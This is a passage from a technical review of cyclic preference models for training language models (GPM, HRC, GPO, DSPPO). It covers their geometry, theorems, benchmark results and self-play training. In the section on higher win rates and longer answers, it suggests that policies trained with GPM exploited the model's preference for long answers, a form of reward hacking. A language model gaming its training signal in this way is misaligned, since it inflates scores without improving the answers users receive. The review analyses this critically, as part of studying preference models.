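4. The scale gate, a second matrix, turns the hidden state at the end of the prompt into one weight λ per plane. The paper requires these weights to be non-negative. In the released code, they are positive and add up to 1.
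5. The contributions of the planes, multiplied by their weights, add up to a raw score: λ₁ (a_i1 b_j1 − b_i1 a_j1) + … + λ_k (a_ik b_jk − b_ik a_jk).
6. Dividing the raw score by a constant called the temperature, here 0.1, gives the log-odds s(i, j). The logistic function turns them into a win probability.

Computing the gate doesn't require a separate run of the model, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot depend on what comes later and is therefore the same for every response to that prompt.

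For example, suppose a model has two planes and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the embedding head | (2, 0) and (1, 2) | (2, 2) and (1, 0) |
| Length of the whole vector | 3 | 3 |
| Embedding | (0.67, 0) and (0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) and (0.33, 0) |

The first plane contributes 0.44 in favor of A, and the second contributes 0.22 in favor of B. The raw score is 0.5 × 0.44 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11. Dividing by 0.1 gives log-odds of 1.1, so A has a 75% chance of being preferred. Changing only the gate's weights can reverse the preference. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the log-odds would be −0.56, and B would have a 64% chance of being preferred.

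The loss for a training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner. In the example with equal weights, the loss is 0.28 if the judge preferred A and 1.40 if the judge preferred B. Training adjusts the two matrices and the language model itself to lower the average loss. If the data contain win probabilities instead of single verdicts, the loss for a pair is the average of the losses for the two outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also give a squared-error version for data with numerical scores.

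### What the fixed length does

Since the embeddings have length 1 and the gate's weights add up to 1, the raw score lies between −1 and 1. If the model used this score directly as log-odds, the win probability could not exceed 0.73, and the loss could not fall below 0.31 even on pairs with an obvious winner. The temperature widens the range of the log-odds to between −10 and 10, which allows probabilities up to 0.99995. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no such limit, so training can always lower the loss on a pair the model already ranks correctly by pushing the two rewards further apart.

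The limit can be tighter with more planes, because the raw score reaches 1 only if the gate puts all its weight on one plane. If four planes have equal weights, the log-odds stay between −2.5 and 2.5, and the win probability cannot exceed 92%.

The case of one plane is especially simple. The gate's only weight is always 1, and all the embeddings lie on a circle, so a response is fully described by its angle θ:

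s(i, j) = 10 sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Each response has one number, its angle, just as it has one rating in Bradley-Terry. Unlike Bradley-Terry, the model uses the sine of the difference between two responses' numbers, and angles repeat after a full turn. A difference of 13 degrees is enough for a 90% preference. At such small angles the sine is almost proportional to the angle, so the angle works like a rating.

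The responses in a preference cycle must span the whole circle, so three responses with equally strong preferences between them must be 120 degrees apart. Each response then beats the next with a probability of 0.9998 (log-odds of 8.7). A milder cycle, in which each response beats the next 60% of the time, doesn't fit in one plane of this kind.

A second plane removes this restriction. If all the response vectors point the same way in the second plane, their components there add nothing to any score but use up part of the vectors' length. The components in the first plane are then shorter, which makes the preferences milder. The same approach reproduces Bradley-Terry exactly, within the limits on the score, if response i has coordinates (r_i, c) in the first plane and the rest of its length in the second. With one plane, Bradley-Terry is an exact special case only if the vectors can vary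 in length.

### The expressiveness theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any skew-symmetric table of scores among n responses, there are embeddings with 2n coordinates that reproduce every score. The proof is essentially the lookup table described earlier, with one plane per response. For a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 1, this gives:

| Response | First coordinates | Second coordinates |
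|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |

For A against B, the plane of A contributes 1 × 0.5 − 0 × 0 = 0.5, the plane of B contributes 0 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the plane of C contributes 0. The total is 1, as required.

A second theorem uses the normal form to show that half as many coordinates are enough when the number of responses is even. The normal form also explains the architecture's two components, whose full names are "eigenvalue scale gate" and "eigenvector embedding head". The weights of the planes come from the eigenvalues of the table, and the coordinates come from its eigenvectors. If there are as many responses as coordinates, the rows of the matrix Q in the normal form have length 1, so embeddings of length 1 with one freely chosen weight per plane can reproduce any table. This is not guaranteed when there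 are more responses than coordinates.

Both theorems use the whole table of scores to choose the vectors. The trained model has to compute each vector from a text it has never seen compared with anything, and the gate has to set the weights from the prompt alone. The models that Zhang and colleagues train also use vectors with at most eight coordinates. By the rank argument, eight coordinates of unrestricted size can reproduce any table of scores among nine responses, including cyclic ones, but only experiments can show whether a language model learns such vectors.

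### A test on constructed cycles

For the first such experiment, Zhang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses to each prompt and AI-generated ratings of each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses A, B and C such that A has a higher rating than B on one criterion, B has a higher rating than C on another, and C has a higher rating than A on a third. They then labeled each pair using only its own criterion, which produced a cycle even though nobody had compared the responses directly.

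Leaving out each of the four criteria in turn gave four data sets of 216 to 363 instances. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on top of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, for 50 passes through the data. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6 | 100.0 |
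| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that Bradley-Terry performs like random guessing. If all three pairs count equally, any ranking of a three-item cycle can reach at most 66.7% accuracy. Bradley-Terry comes within about five points of this ceiling on three of the four data sets. Most of its gap to GPM is therefore the 33 points that no rating model could gain.

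GPM's perfect score shows that ordinary training can find vectors that go all the way round the circle, which a proof that such vectors exist doesn't guarantee. But the test used the same prompts as the training, with different pairs of responses. The model has two billion parameters and made 50 passes over a few hundred examples, so it may have memorized how the responses to each prompt relate. The experiment is therefore not evidence that GPM can predict a cycle among responses to a new prompt.

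It is also unclear how much the test pairs differed from the training pairs, because the paper doesn't describe how they were split. The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy of about 62% suggests that the split wasn't simply two pairs from each cycle for training and the third for testing. With that split, a Bradley-Terry model that had learned that A beats B and B beats C would predict that A beats C, and would get the test pair wrong every time. The team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, General Preference, lists seven models but no data sets, so outsiders can't look up the split there.

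The labels are also artificial because their cycles come from changing the criterion between pairs. A judge who gave the four criteria fixed weights would never produce a cycle. The model's input doesn't indicate which criterion applies to each pair.

Zhang and colleagues present two examples from UltraFeedback that are meant to show cycles without a change of criteria. In the first, the prompt asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. Response A mixes up several institutions, B contains serious factual errors, and C gives a thorough history of a different museum. The paper lists these ratings:

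| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The paper argues that A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B at least discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. But C has the highest total and beats B on every criterion except truthfulness, so the cycle still depends on switching between criteria or between evaluators. The second example, about a school cooking competition, has the same problem, since A beats B only on instruction following and B beats C only on honesty. Majority votes among different evaluators could form a cycle, as in Condorcet's case, but the paper reports no votes on these pairs.

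### RewardBench

The main test of accuracy on ordinary data is RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. Its four categories are chat, difficult chat questions with subtle traps, safety, and reasoning, which includes code. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, after removing examples that overlap with the benchmark. They used Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as base models. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

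| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

GPM gains 7.4 points on Gemma and 1.3 on Llama. On Llama, the whole gain comes from the two chat categories, and GPM does slightly worse on safety and reasoning. The GPM rows show the best benchmark result from four embedding sizes, which favors GPM a little.

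These gains don't show that GPM has captured cycles. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and each RewardBench item has only two, one chosen and one rejected. A model is correct on an item if it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so a reward model could in principle get every item right by giving the chosen response the higher reward. Bradley-Terry's errors on these items therefore come from scoring the responses wrongly, not from its inability to represent cycles.

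The smallest version of GPM, which has a single plane, supports the same conclusion. It averages 80.33 on Gemma and 91.37 on Llama, which accounts for 5.5 of the 7.4 points gained on Gemma and 0.8 of the 1.3 on Llama. This version represents each response only by an angle, which works like a rating for most preferences. GPM therefore achieves most of its improvement with only one number per response.

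### Other explanations for the gain

GPM differs from the Bradley-Terry model in several ways unrelated to cycles. For example, its embeddings have a fixed length, which limits its scores and might keep it from becoming overconfident about the training pairs. It also has a gate that weights each plane according to the prompt. Neither feature can explain most of the gain on Gemma, because versions of GPM without the gate, the fixed length or both still average between 80.2 and 82.1.

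Vectors of free length can also help without any cycles, because they let the comparison itself depend on the prompt. The score of one plane can be rewritten as

a_i b_j − b_i a_j = a_i (b_j − b_i) − b_i (a_j − a_i)

The two brackets are the differences between the responses, and the numbers in front of them are weights taken from response i. If all the responses to a prompt about code have embeddings near (1, 0), the score is roughly b_j − b_i, so only the second coordinate matters. For a prompt whose responses lie near (0, 1), only the first matters. A Bradley-Terry model has to do this kind of weighting inside the language model, before it outputs a single reward. It may well be able to learn this, but could need more data.

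The temperature is perhaps the most important difference. Zhang and colleagues divide GPM's score by 0.1, a value they chose using validation data, but the Bradley-Terry loss they give has no temperature. An optimizer such as AdamW changes each parameter by an amount that hardly depends on the overall scale of the loss. If the model divides its score by 0.1, the same change in the output matrix shifts the log-odds ten times as far. Two passes over 80,000 pairs in batches of 32 give only about 5,000 updates, at a low learning rate, so the Bradley-Terry model may not have learned enough.

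A later replication fits this explanation, at least for Gemma. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both models at a temperature of 0.1, using code based on the official GPM implementation. The table compares their RewardBench averages with those in the published GPM paper and its first version, *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). All the GPM figures are for one plane.

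| Base model and source | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, first version (2024) | 68.9 | 71.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2B, published version (2025) | 74.85 | 80.33 | 5.48 |
| Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first version (2024) | 91.1 | 91.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, published version (2025) | 90.56 | 91.37 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

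On Gemma, GPM's accuracy in the replication is close to the published figure, but Bradley-Terry's is almost five points higher, which shrinks the gap between the two models from 5.5 points to 1.2. In the chat category, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rises from 67.3% to 81.6%. The missing temperature in the original baseline could explain these changes, but Huang and colleagues did not vary the temperature on its own, so some other difference in the training could be responsible.

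The results on Llama are steadier. The Bradley-Terry model scores about the same with and without the temperature, and GPM's advantage is between 0.6 and 0.8 points in all three sources. A small real advantage is therefore plausible, and the temperature explanation, if correct, applies mainly to the weaker base model.

The Gemma figures depend heavily on the setup. The Bradley-Terry average ranges from 68.9 to 79.8 across the three sources, a wider spread than any gain Zhang and colleagues report. The best GPM result in the first version of the paper, 74.5, is slightly below the Bradley-Terry result in the published version. The first version doesn't mention removing overlapping examples from the training data, but overlap probably doesn't explain its lower figures, since overlap would normally raise scores.

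GPM's advantage also mostly disappeared when Huang and colleagues evaluated the same models on RewardBench 2, a harder test where the task is to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. On Gemma, Bradley-Terry averages 55.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPM with one plane and 56.4% with two. On Llama, Bradley-Terry and GPM with one plane both average 70.1%, and GPM with two planes averages 69.7%.

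## The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an explicit reward

Huang and colleagues presented the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's embedding, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They retrained Bradley-Terry and GPM models as baselines.

Huang and colleagues use the board game *Stratego* as an analogy. Higher ranks beat lower ones, so most of the game follows a single ranking. But the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine, and the mine destroys the marshal. They suppose that preferences between responses also mix a broad ranking by quality with cycles over things like style, and they argue that a model should represent the two separately.

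### The formula

HRC gives each response a reward r_i and a GPM embedding. Before the division by the temperature, the score is

C₁ (r_i − r_j) + C₂ [λ₁² (a_i1 b_j1 − b_i1 a_j1) + … + λ_k² (a_ik b_jk − b_ik a_jk)]

This is the prediction formula of multidimensional Elo with adjustable weights. The difference is that a language model computes the ratings and vectors from the text. Three small output layers share one language model:

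- The reward layer turns the last hidden state of the response into one number. HRC clips this number to the range from −δ to δ, which keeps the scores bounded.
- The embedding layer works as in GPM, and every embedding has length 1.
- The gate sets each plane's λ, as in GPM. The formula applies it to both vectors, which is why λ appears squared. It has no effect on the reward.

The constants C₁ and C₂ set the balance between the reward and the planes. The paper gives no values for them or for δ. Because of clipping, two responses get the same reward if the reward layer's output is above δ for both, and the model can then distinguish them only through the planes.

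A reward difference is a plane with one coordinate held constant, so HRC with k planes is a restricted form of GPM with k + 1 planes and vectors of varying length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence. That larger GPM can therefore represent everything HRC can. HRC's advantage may be that the restriction makes the right scores easier to learn.

### A cycle and an item that beats all of it

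The main argument for HRC concerns a dominant item, one that beats every member of a cycle. For example, one response may be clearly better than three others that form a cycle.

A single plane cannot represent an item that beats every member of a cycle. By the half-turn criterion, the members of a cycle surround the origin, but an item beats only those less than a half turn counterclockwise from it. Wherever the dominant item is placed, at least one member of the cycle ties with it or beats it.

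This part of the argument was already known. Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, studied which patterns of winners fit in a given number of planes, ignoring the sizes of the scores. They proved that a pattern without ties fits in one plane unless it contains a three-item cycle together with an item that beats all three or loses to all three. Reversing an item's vector reverses all its results, so if one of these two exceptions fit in a plane, the other would too.

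With two planes, the problem disappears. Huang and colleagues put the cycle in the first plane and use the second only to separate the dominant item from the rest. For rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats the other three, their construction gives:

| Move | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | (−0.5, 0.866) | (1, 0) |
| Paper | (−0.5, −0.866) | (1, 0) |
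| Dominant move | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Rock, scissors and paper have the same vector in the second plane, so that plane adds nothing to the scores between them. The first plane gives the usual cycle, with scores of 0.866. The dominant move is at the origin of the first plane, so its scores come only from the second plane, where it scores 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1 against each of the others.

These vectors have different lengths, while GPM requires a fixed length. They can be rescaled to meet this requirement, which changes the size of their scores but not the signs. With every vector scaled to length 1, equal gate weights that sum to 1, and a temperature of 0.1, each winner in the cycle beats its loser with 90% probability, and the dominant move beats each of the others with 97% probability.

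### Does some cycle defeat every GPM?

Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle to which GPM cannot add a dominant item. They conclude that GPM represents rankings in a brittle way, because complicated cycles can use up the space that a dominant item needs.

The proof places n items evenly around a circle and gives each item the same coordinates in all d planes. The score between two items is d sin(θ_j − θ_i), so the items form a cycle. A new item's score against an item on the circle at angle θ is a sum of sine waves in θ, which is itself a single sine wave. This wave is positive on only half of the circle, so with enough items on the circle, the new item must lose to some of them.

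This shows that one particular embedding of the cycle leaves no room for a dominant item, but the claim is about every embedding. For this cycle, the claim is false whenever there are at least two planes, because the same scores fit in a single plane if each vector has length √d. The dominant item can then go in one of the other planes, which are all free, as in the construction above. Rajkumar and colleagues warn about this step in their own theory, where a dominant item is impossible only if every embedding of the other items rules it out.

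If "cycle" means only that each item beats the next and the last beats the first, a GPM with two planes can represent a cycle of any length. The claim can still hold if the model must reproduce the exact scores, but showing this requires a different example. Suppose five items are arranged in a circle, and each scores 1.54 against the next item and −0.36 against the one after that. Each item's scores then add up to zero, and the score table has rank 4, so a two-plane model needs both planes to represent it. In any such embedding, the five vectors add up to zero. A sixth item's scores against the five therefore also add up to zero, so it cannot beat them all. Either a third plane or HRC's reward would solve this problem.

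Some patterns also fail when only the winners matter. Rajkumar and colleagues describe 11 items where each beats five others and any two beat exactly two items in common. They prove that these items, together with one that beats them all, do not fit in two planes. They also prove that representing every possible pattern among n items takes at least √n coordinates, so any fixed number of planes is too few for some large patterns. This limits HRC too, since its number of planes is fixed.

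If a pattern of winners fits in k planes, the same pattern with a dominant item added fits in k + 1. HRC's reward can therefore save at most one plane for a dominant item.

HRC's guarantee holds only if the largest possible reward advantage exceeds whatever the dominant item loses in the planes. Huang and colleagues say that a large enough reward can always outweigh the planes, whose contribution is bounded, but clipping also limits the reward advantage to at most 2δC₁. Without values for δ, C₁ and C₂, it is unclear whether the trained models meet this condition.

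### The test with a dominant response

Huang and colleagues tested the argument on cycles built from UltraFeedback the same way Zhang and colleagues built theirs, but added to each a fourth response that is better than the other three on all the selected criteria. Each prompt thus gives six pairs, three within the cycle and three with the dominant response.

Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the level expected from a model that gets all three dominant pairs right and guesses the rest, and then towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% faster than GPM with two planes and had a higher final accuracy, even with only one plane besides its reward. GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycles.

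The one-plane model fails because its geometry lets it get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%, the same as Bradley-Terry. The two-plane model is a more informative comparison because it and HRC can both represent all six preferences, so HRC's advantage must come from how easily it learns them. This fits the idea that an explicit reward makes preferences easier to learn, but the evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report each model's final accuracy or the number of prompts, and doesn't mention any held-out test pairs.

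### RewardBench 2

To test the models on ordinary data, Huang and colleagues trained them all on the same Skywork pairs with the same settings. They evaluated them mainly on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, picking one of the four responses at random would score 25% on average. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. The table also includes results on the older RewardBench, and all figures are percentages.

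| Model | RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 | 79.76 | 90.46 |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 | 80.99 | 91.14 |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 | 80.79 | 91.08 |
| HRC, reward and one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 | 82.20 | 91.84 |
| HRC, reward and two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 | 81.78 | 91.99 |

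On RewardBench 2, the best HRC model outscores the best baseline by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. On Llama, models with planes but no reward did not improve on Bradley-Terry.

The leads amount to a few dozen prompts. For each base model, the next table gives the difference in the number of prompts answered correctly between HRC with one plane and the best baseline.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemma, HRC minus GPM with two planes | Llama, HRC minus Bradley-Terry |
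|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | +21 | +18 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | −1 | +1 |
| Math | 183 | −5 | −8 |
| Safety | 450 | +4 | +1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | +17 | +19 |
| Ties | 102 | +2 | +1 |

Huang and colleagues single out the Ties domain as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences well. Each question in this domain has several correct answers, as when a model is asked to name a color of the rainbow. A good model should prefer any correct answer to any wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. But on both base models, HRC beats the best baseline in this domain by one prompt out of 102. All the reported Ties figures also correspond to whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that they measure plain accuracy rather than the official score, which also takes into account whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger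 than the spread among the correct ones.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error estimates, which matters for gaps this small. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the scores within each pair differ by about one point. The limited number of prompts adds a standard error of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 points to each model's average, although the error in the difference between two models is probably smaller because they are tested on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model with the same version of Llama and Skywork data scores 70.5, which would cut HRC's lead on Llama to less than half a point. This comparison is rough because they picked that model from several runs and used the official Ties score.

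Huang and colleagues also removed the gate, the clipping and the fixed length one at a time, for two sizes of HRC on each base model. They conclude that these parts help, but three of the 12 removals improved the average. The best of all the Llama models, at 71.25%, has no fixed length. Removing the gate from the best Gemma model lowers its score to 56.49%, barely above GPM's. These removals change the score by about as much as HRC's lead over the baselines.

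Both sizes of HRC beat every baseline on both base models and both benchmarks. This consistency would be unlikely if HRC were no better, so a small real improvement is plausible. But as on the original RewardBench, such an improvement would not be evidence of cyclic preferences, because a single reward can rank correct responses above wrong ones.

### Why the embeddings should average to zero

HRC is meant to separate the ranking from the cycles, with the reward holding the transitive component and the planes the cyclic one. But as in multidimensional Elo, vectors that do not average to zero can absorb part of the ranking. The average score that response i gets from one plane, before weighting, is

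t_i = a_i b̄ − b_i ā

where (ā, b̄) is the average of all the vectors. Unless that average is (0, 0), t_i acts as a second reward.

Huang and colleagues argue that embeddings of length 1 average to zero if they are spread evenly in all directions, but nothing in the training forces them to spread evenly. For the Gemma model with one plane, Huang and colleagues measured an average embedding of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. A length of 0 would mean that the embeddings are balanced, and a length of 1 would mean that they are all identical. Depending on its angle, a response can therefore have an average score of up to 0.53 from the plane, compared with a maximum of 1 in any single comparison. Huang and colleagues accept that the plane may be capturing part of the ranking.

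The split can be corrected after training without changing any score. Subtracting the average from every vector gives centered coordinates a′ and b′, and

a_i b_j − b_i a_j = (t_i − t_j) + (a′_i b′_j − b′_i a′_j)

The first bracket is a difference of ratings and can move into the reward, multiplied by the plane's weight. The second is purely cyclic.

The average has to be over responses to the same prompt, because the model compares only those. The reported average appears to cover many prompts, so even a value of zero would not guarantee a clean split between the reward and the cyclic part. For example, the responses to each prompt might lie close together on the circle, but in a different direction for each prompt. The overall average could then be zero even though the plane ranks the responses to each prompt without any cycles.

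The training data do little to determine the right split between the reward and the planes. If a prompt has only two responses, their score has no cyclic component, and the model can fit it equally well with the reward or with a plane. How the model divides the score depends on the training process and on what carries over from other prompts, so the size of each part is weak evidence of how cyclic the preferences are. The split still matters in practice because the self-play method in the same paper weights the reward and the planes differently as training proceeds.

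## Training language models on embedding scores

Developers also use preference models to train other language models. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training shifts probability toward the responses that the preference model favors. With a reward model, those are the responses with high rewards. GPM and HRC score pairs of responses, so the training method first has to turn pairwise scores into one number per response.

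### Averaging over the policy's own responses

The usual way is to sample K responses to the same prompt from the policy and average each one's scores against all of them:

ŝ_i = [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, K)] / K

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this average is the response's reward minus the average reward of the samples. Averaging subtracts the same amount from every response's reward, so it doesn't change the order of the responses.

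When preferences form a cycle, the average depends on what the policy currently produces. The table uses the rock, scissors and paper example from the first section, where each winning score is 0.866.

| Mix of samples | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 25% scissors, 25% paper | 0 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 25% rock, 25% scissors, 50% paper | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

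In the balanced mix, every response gains as much from the one it beats as it loses to the one that beats it, so its average score is zero and the cycle gives no training signal, however strong it is. Once the policy produces too much rock, paper's average score becomes positive and training makes paper more probable. If paper then becomes too common, the same happens to scissors.

The same holds for any plane. As the previous section showed, a response's average score in a plane depends only on its own vector and the average vector of the samples. With a fixed mix of samples, a plane therefore ranks responses as a reward does. A cycle can affect training only by changing this ranking as the mix changes, so training has to sample the policy repeatedly.

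### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences cycle, no single response is best. A natural target for training is then an equilibrium policy, against which no other policy has a positive average score. Nash averaging uses the same kind of equilibrium to weight a population of players. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time.

In the uneven cycle of budget proposals from the first section, A beats B with a score of 0.85, while B beats C and C beats A with scores of 0.20 each. The equilibrium policy proposes A and B 16% of the time each and C 68% of the time. C is the most common because A's large wins over B must be rare to balance its small losses to C, and B's large losses to A must be rare to balance its small wins over C. Against this mix, every proposal has an average score of zero.

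The equilibrium depends on whether the method averages log-odds or win probabilities. If a response beats each of nine others 60% of the time and a tenth only 1% of the time, its average win probability is 54%, but its average log-odds are −0.09. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages win probabilities and would make this response more probable, while a method that averages log-odds would make it less probable.

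### General Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues paired GPM with a training method that averages log-odds, General Preference Optimization (GPO). It works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several responses per prompt, GPM computes their average scores, and training fits a new policy to them. The loss for response i is

[ ln(π_new(i) / π_old(i)) − (ŝ_i / β − ln Z) ]²

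where π_old(i) and π_new(i) are the response's probabilities under the old and new policies, and β controls the size of the step. The loss is zero if the new probability is the old one times e^(ŝ_i/β), divided by Z. With β = 1, an average score of 0.5 multiplies a response's probability by 1.65 before the division. The normalizer Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Computing Z exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Zhang and colleagues set ln Z to zero. They argue that late in training the policy is near equilibrium, where the average scores are close to zero. The error is small more generally because the samples' average scores always add up to zero, as each pair's score enters once with each sign. For small steps, ln Z is therefore only about half the variance of ŝ_i/β. Omitting it makes the target probability of every response slightly too high, by the same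 factor.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T. The average policy answers each prompt with one of the T policies, picked at random. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that every round fits its targets exactly, and that β grows like √T.

This guarantee has little bearing on the experiments, which run for three rounds and test the policy from each round rather than the average. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the individual policies spiral away from the equal mix, and only their average converges. For example, starting from 50% rock, 25% scissors and 25% paper, one exact update with β = 1 gives 49% rock, 20% scissors and 31% paper. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the equal mix, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, rises from 0.057 to 0.068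 and keeps rising in every later round.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM as a training signal by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPO and with SPPO, using either GPM or a Bradley-Terry reward model in each case. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers from GPT-4-turbo. The judge in the main results was also GPT-4-turbo. Language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the rate would be if the answers were equally long. The table gives win rates in percent for the third round.

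| Preference model size and method | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM | Average length, Bradley-Terry | Average length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

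All of these policies improve greatly on the untrained model, which has a length-controlled win rate of 23.07%. GPM gives the higher raw win rate in all four settings, which Zhang and colleagues emphasize, but its length-controlled win rate is lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The same pattern appears in the third round with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

GPM's answers are also longer in every setting, averaging up to 3,249 tokens. The paper labels the lengths as tokens, but characters seem more likely, since 2,000 tokens would be about 1,500 words. In the length-controlled comparison, GPM was ahead in two of the four settings after one round of training and behind in all four after two.

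Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognize the value of comprehensive answers, which the length-controlled win rate penalizes. MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigns to two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, don't support this for the longest answers. The policy whose answers had an average length of 3,249 scored 7.54, below both its Bradley-Terry counterpart (8.26) and the untrained model (8.03). In the other three settings, policies trained with the two preference models scored within 0.13 of each other. A simpler explanation is that GPM learned to favor long answers and the policy exploited this.

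Dividing the log-ratio in GPO's loss by the response's length did not solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-controlled win rates after one round with the 2B models were 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry, compared with 55.66% and 53.15% without the division. The answers didn't become shorter either.

The evidence for GPO itself is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues say that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO, but in the third round it does so only with the 2B preference models. With the 8B models, SPPO has the higher win rate in all four comparisons, both raw and length-controlled.

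### Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization

HRC has a separate reward, so a training method can change the balance between the reward and the planes over time. Huang and colleagues do this in Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It is SPPO with a score that changes from round to round:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × reward part + (1 − λ/√t) × plane part

Here t is the number of the round, and λ is a constant, not a plane's weight. The idea is to teach the policy general quality first and the finer, possibly cyclic preferences later. In the main experiments λ is 1, which gives these weights:

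| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the planes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The planes have no influence in the first round, and training stops after the third, long before the two weights are close to equal. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium of the full model at the rate 1/√T. As with GPO, we can infer little about three rounds of training from a result about many rounds.

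They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on five sampled responses per prompt. The table gives third-round win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, judged by GPT-4-turbo.

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval length-controlled, 2B | AlpacaEval length-controlled, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
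| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

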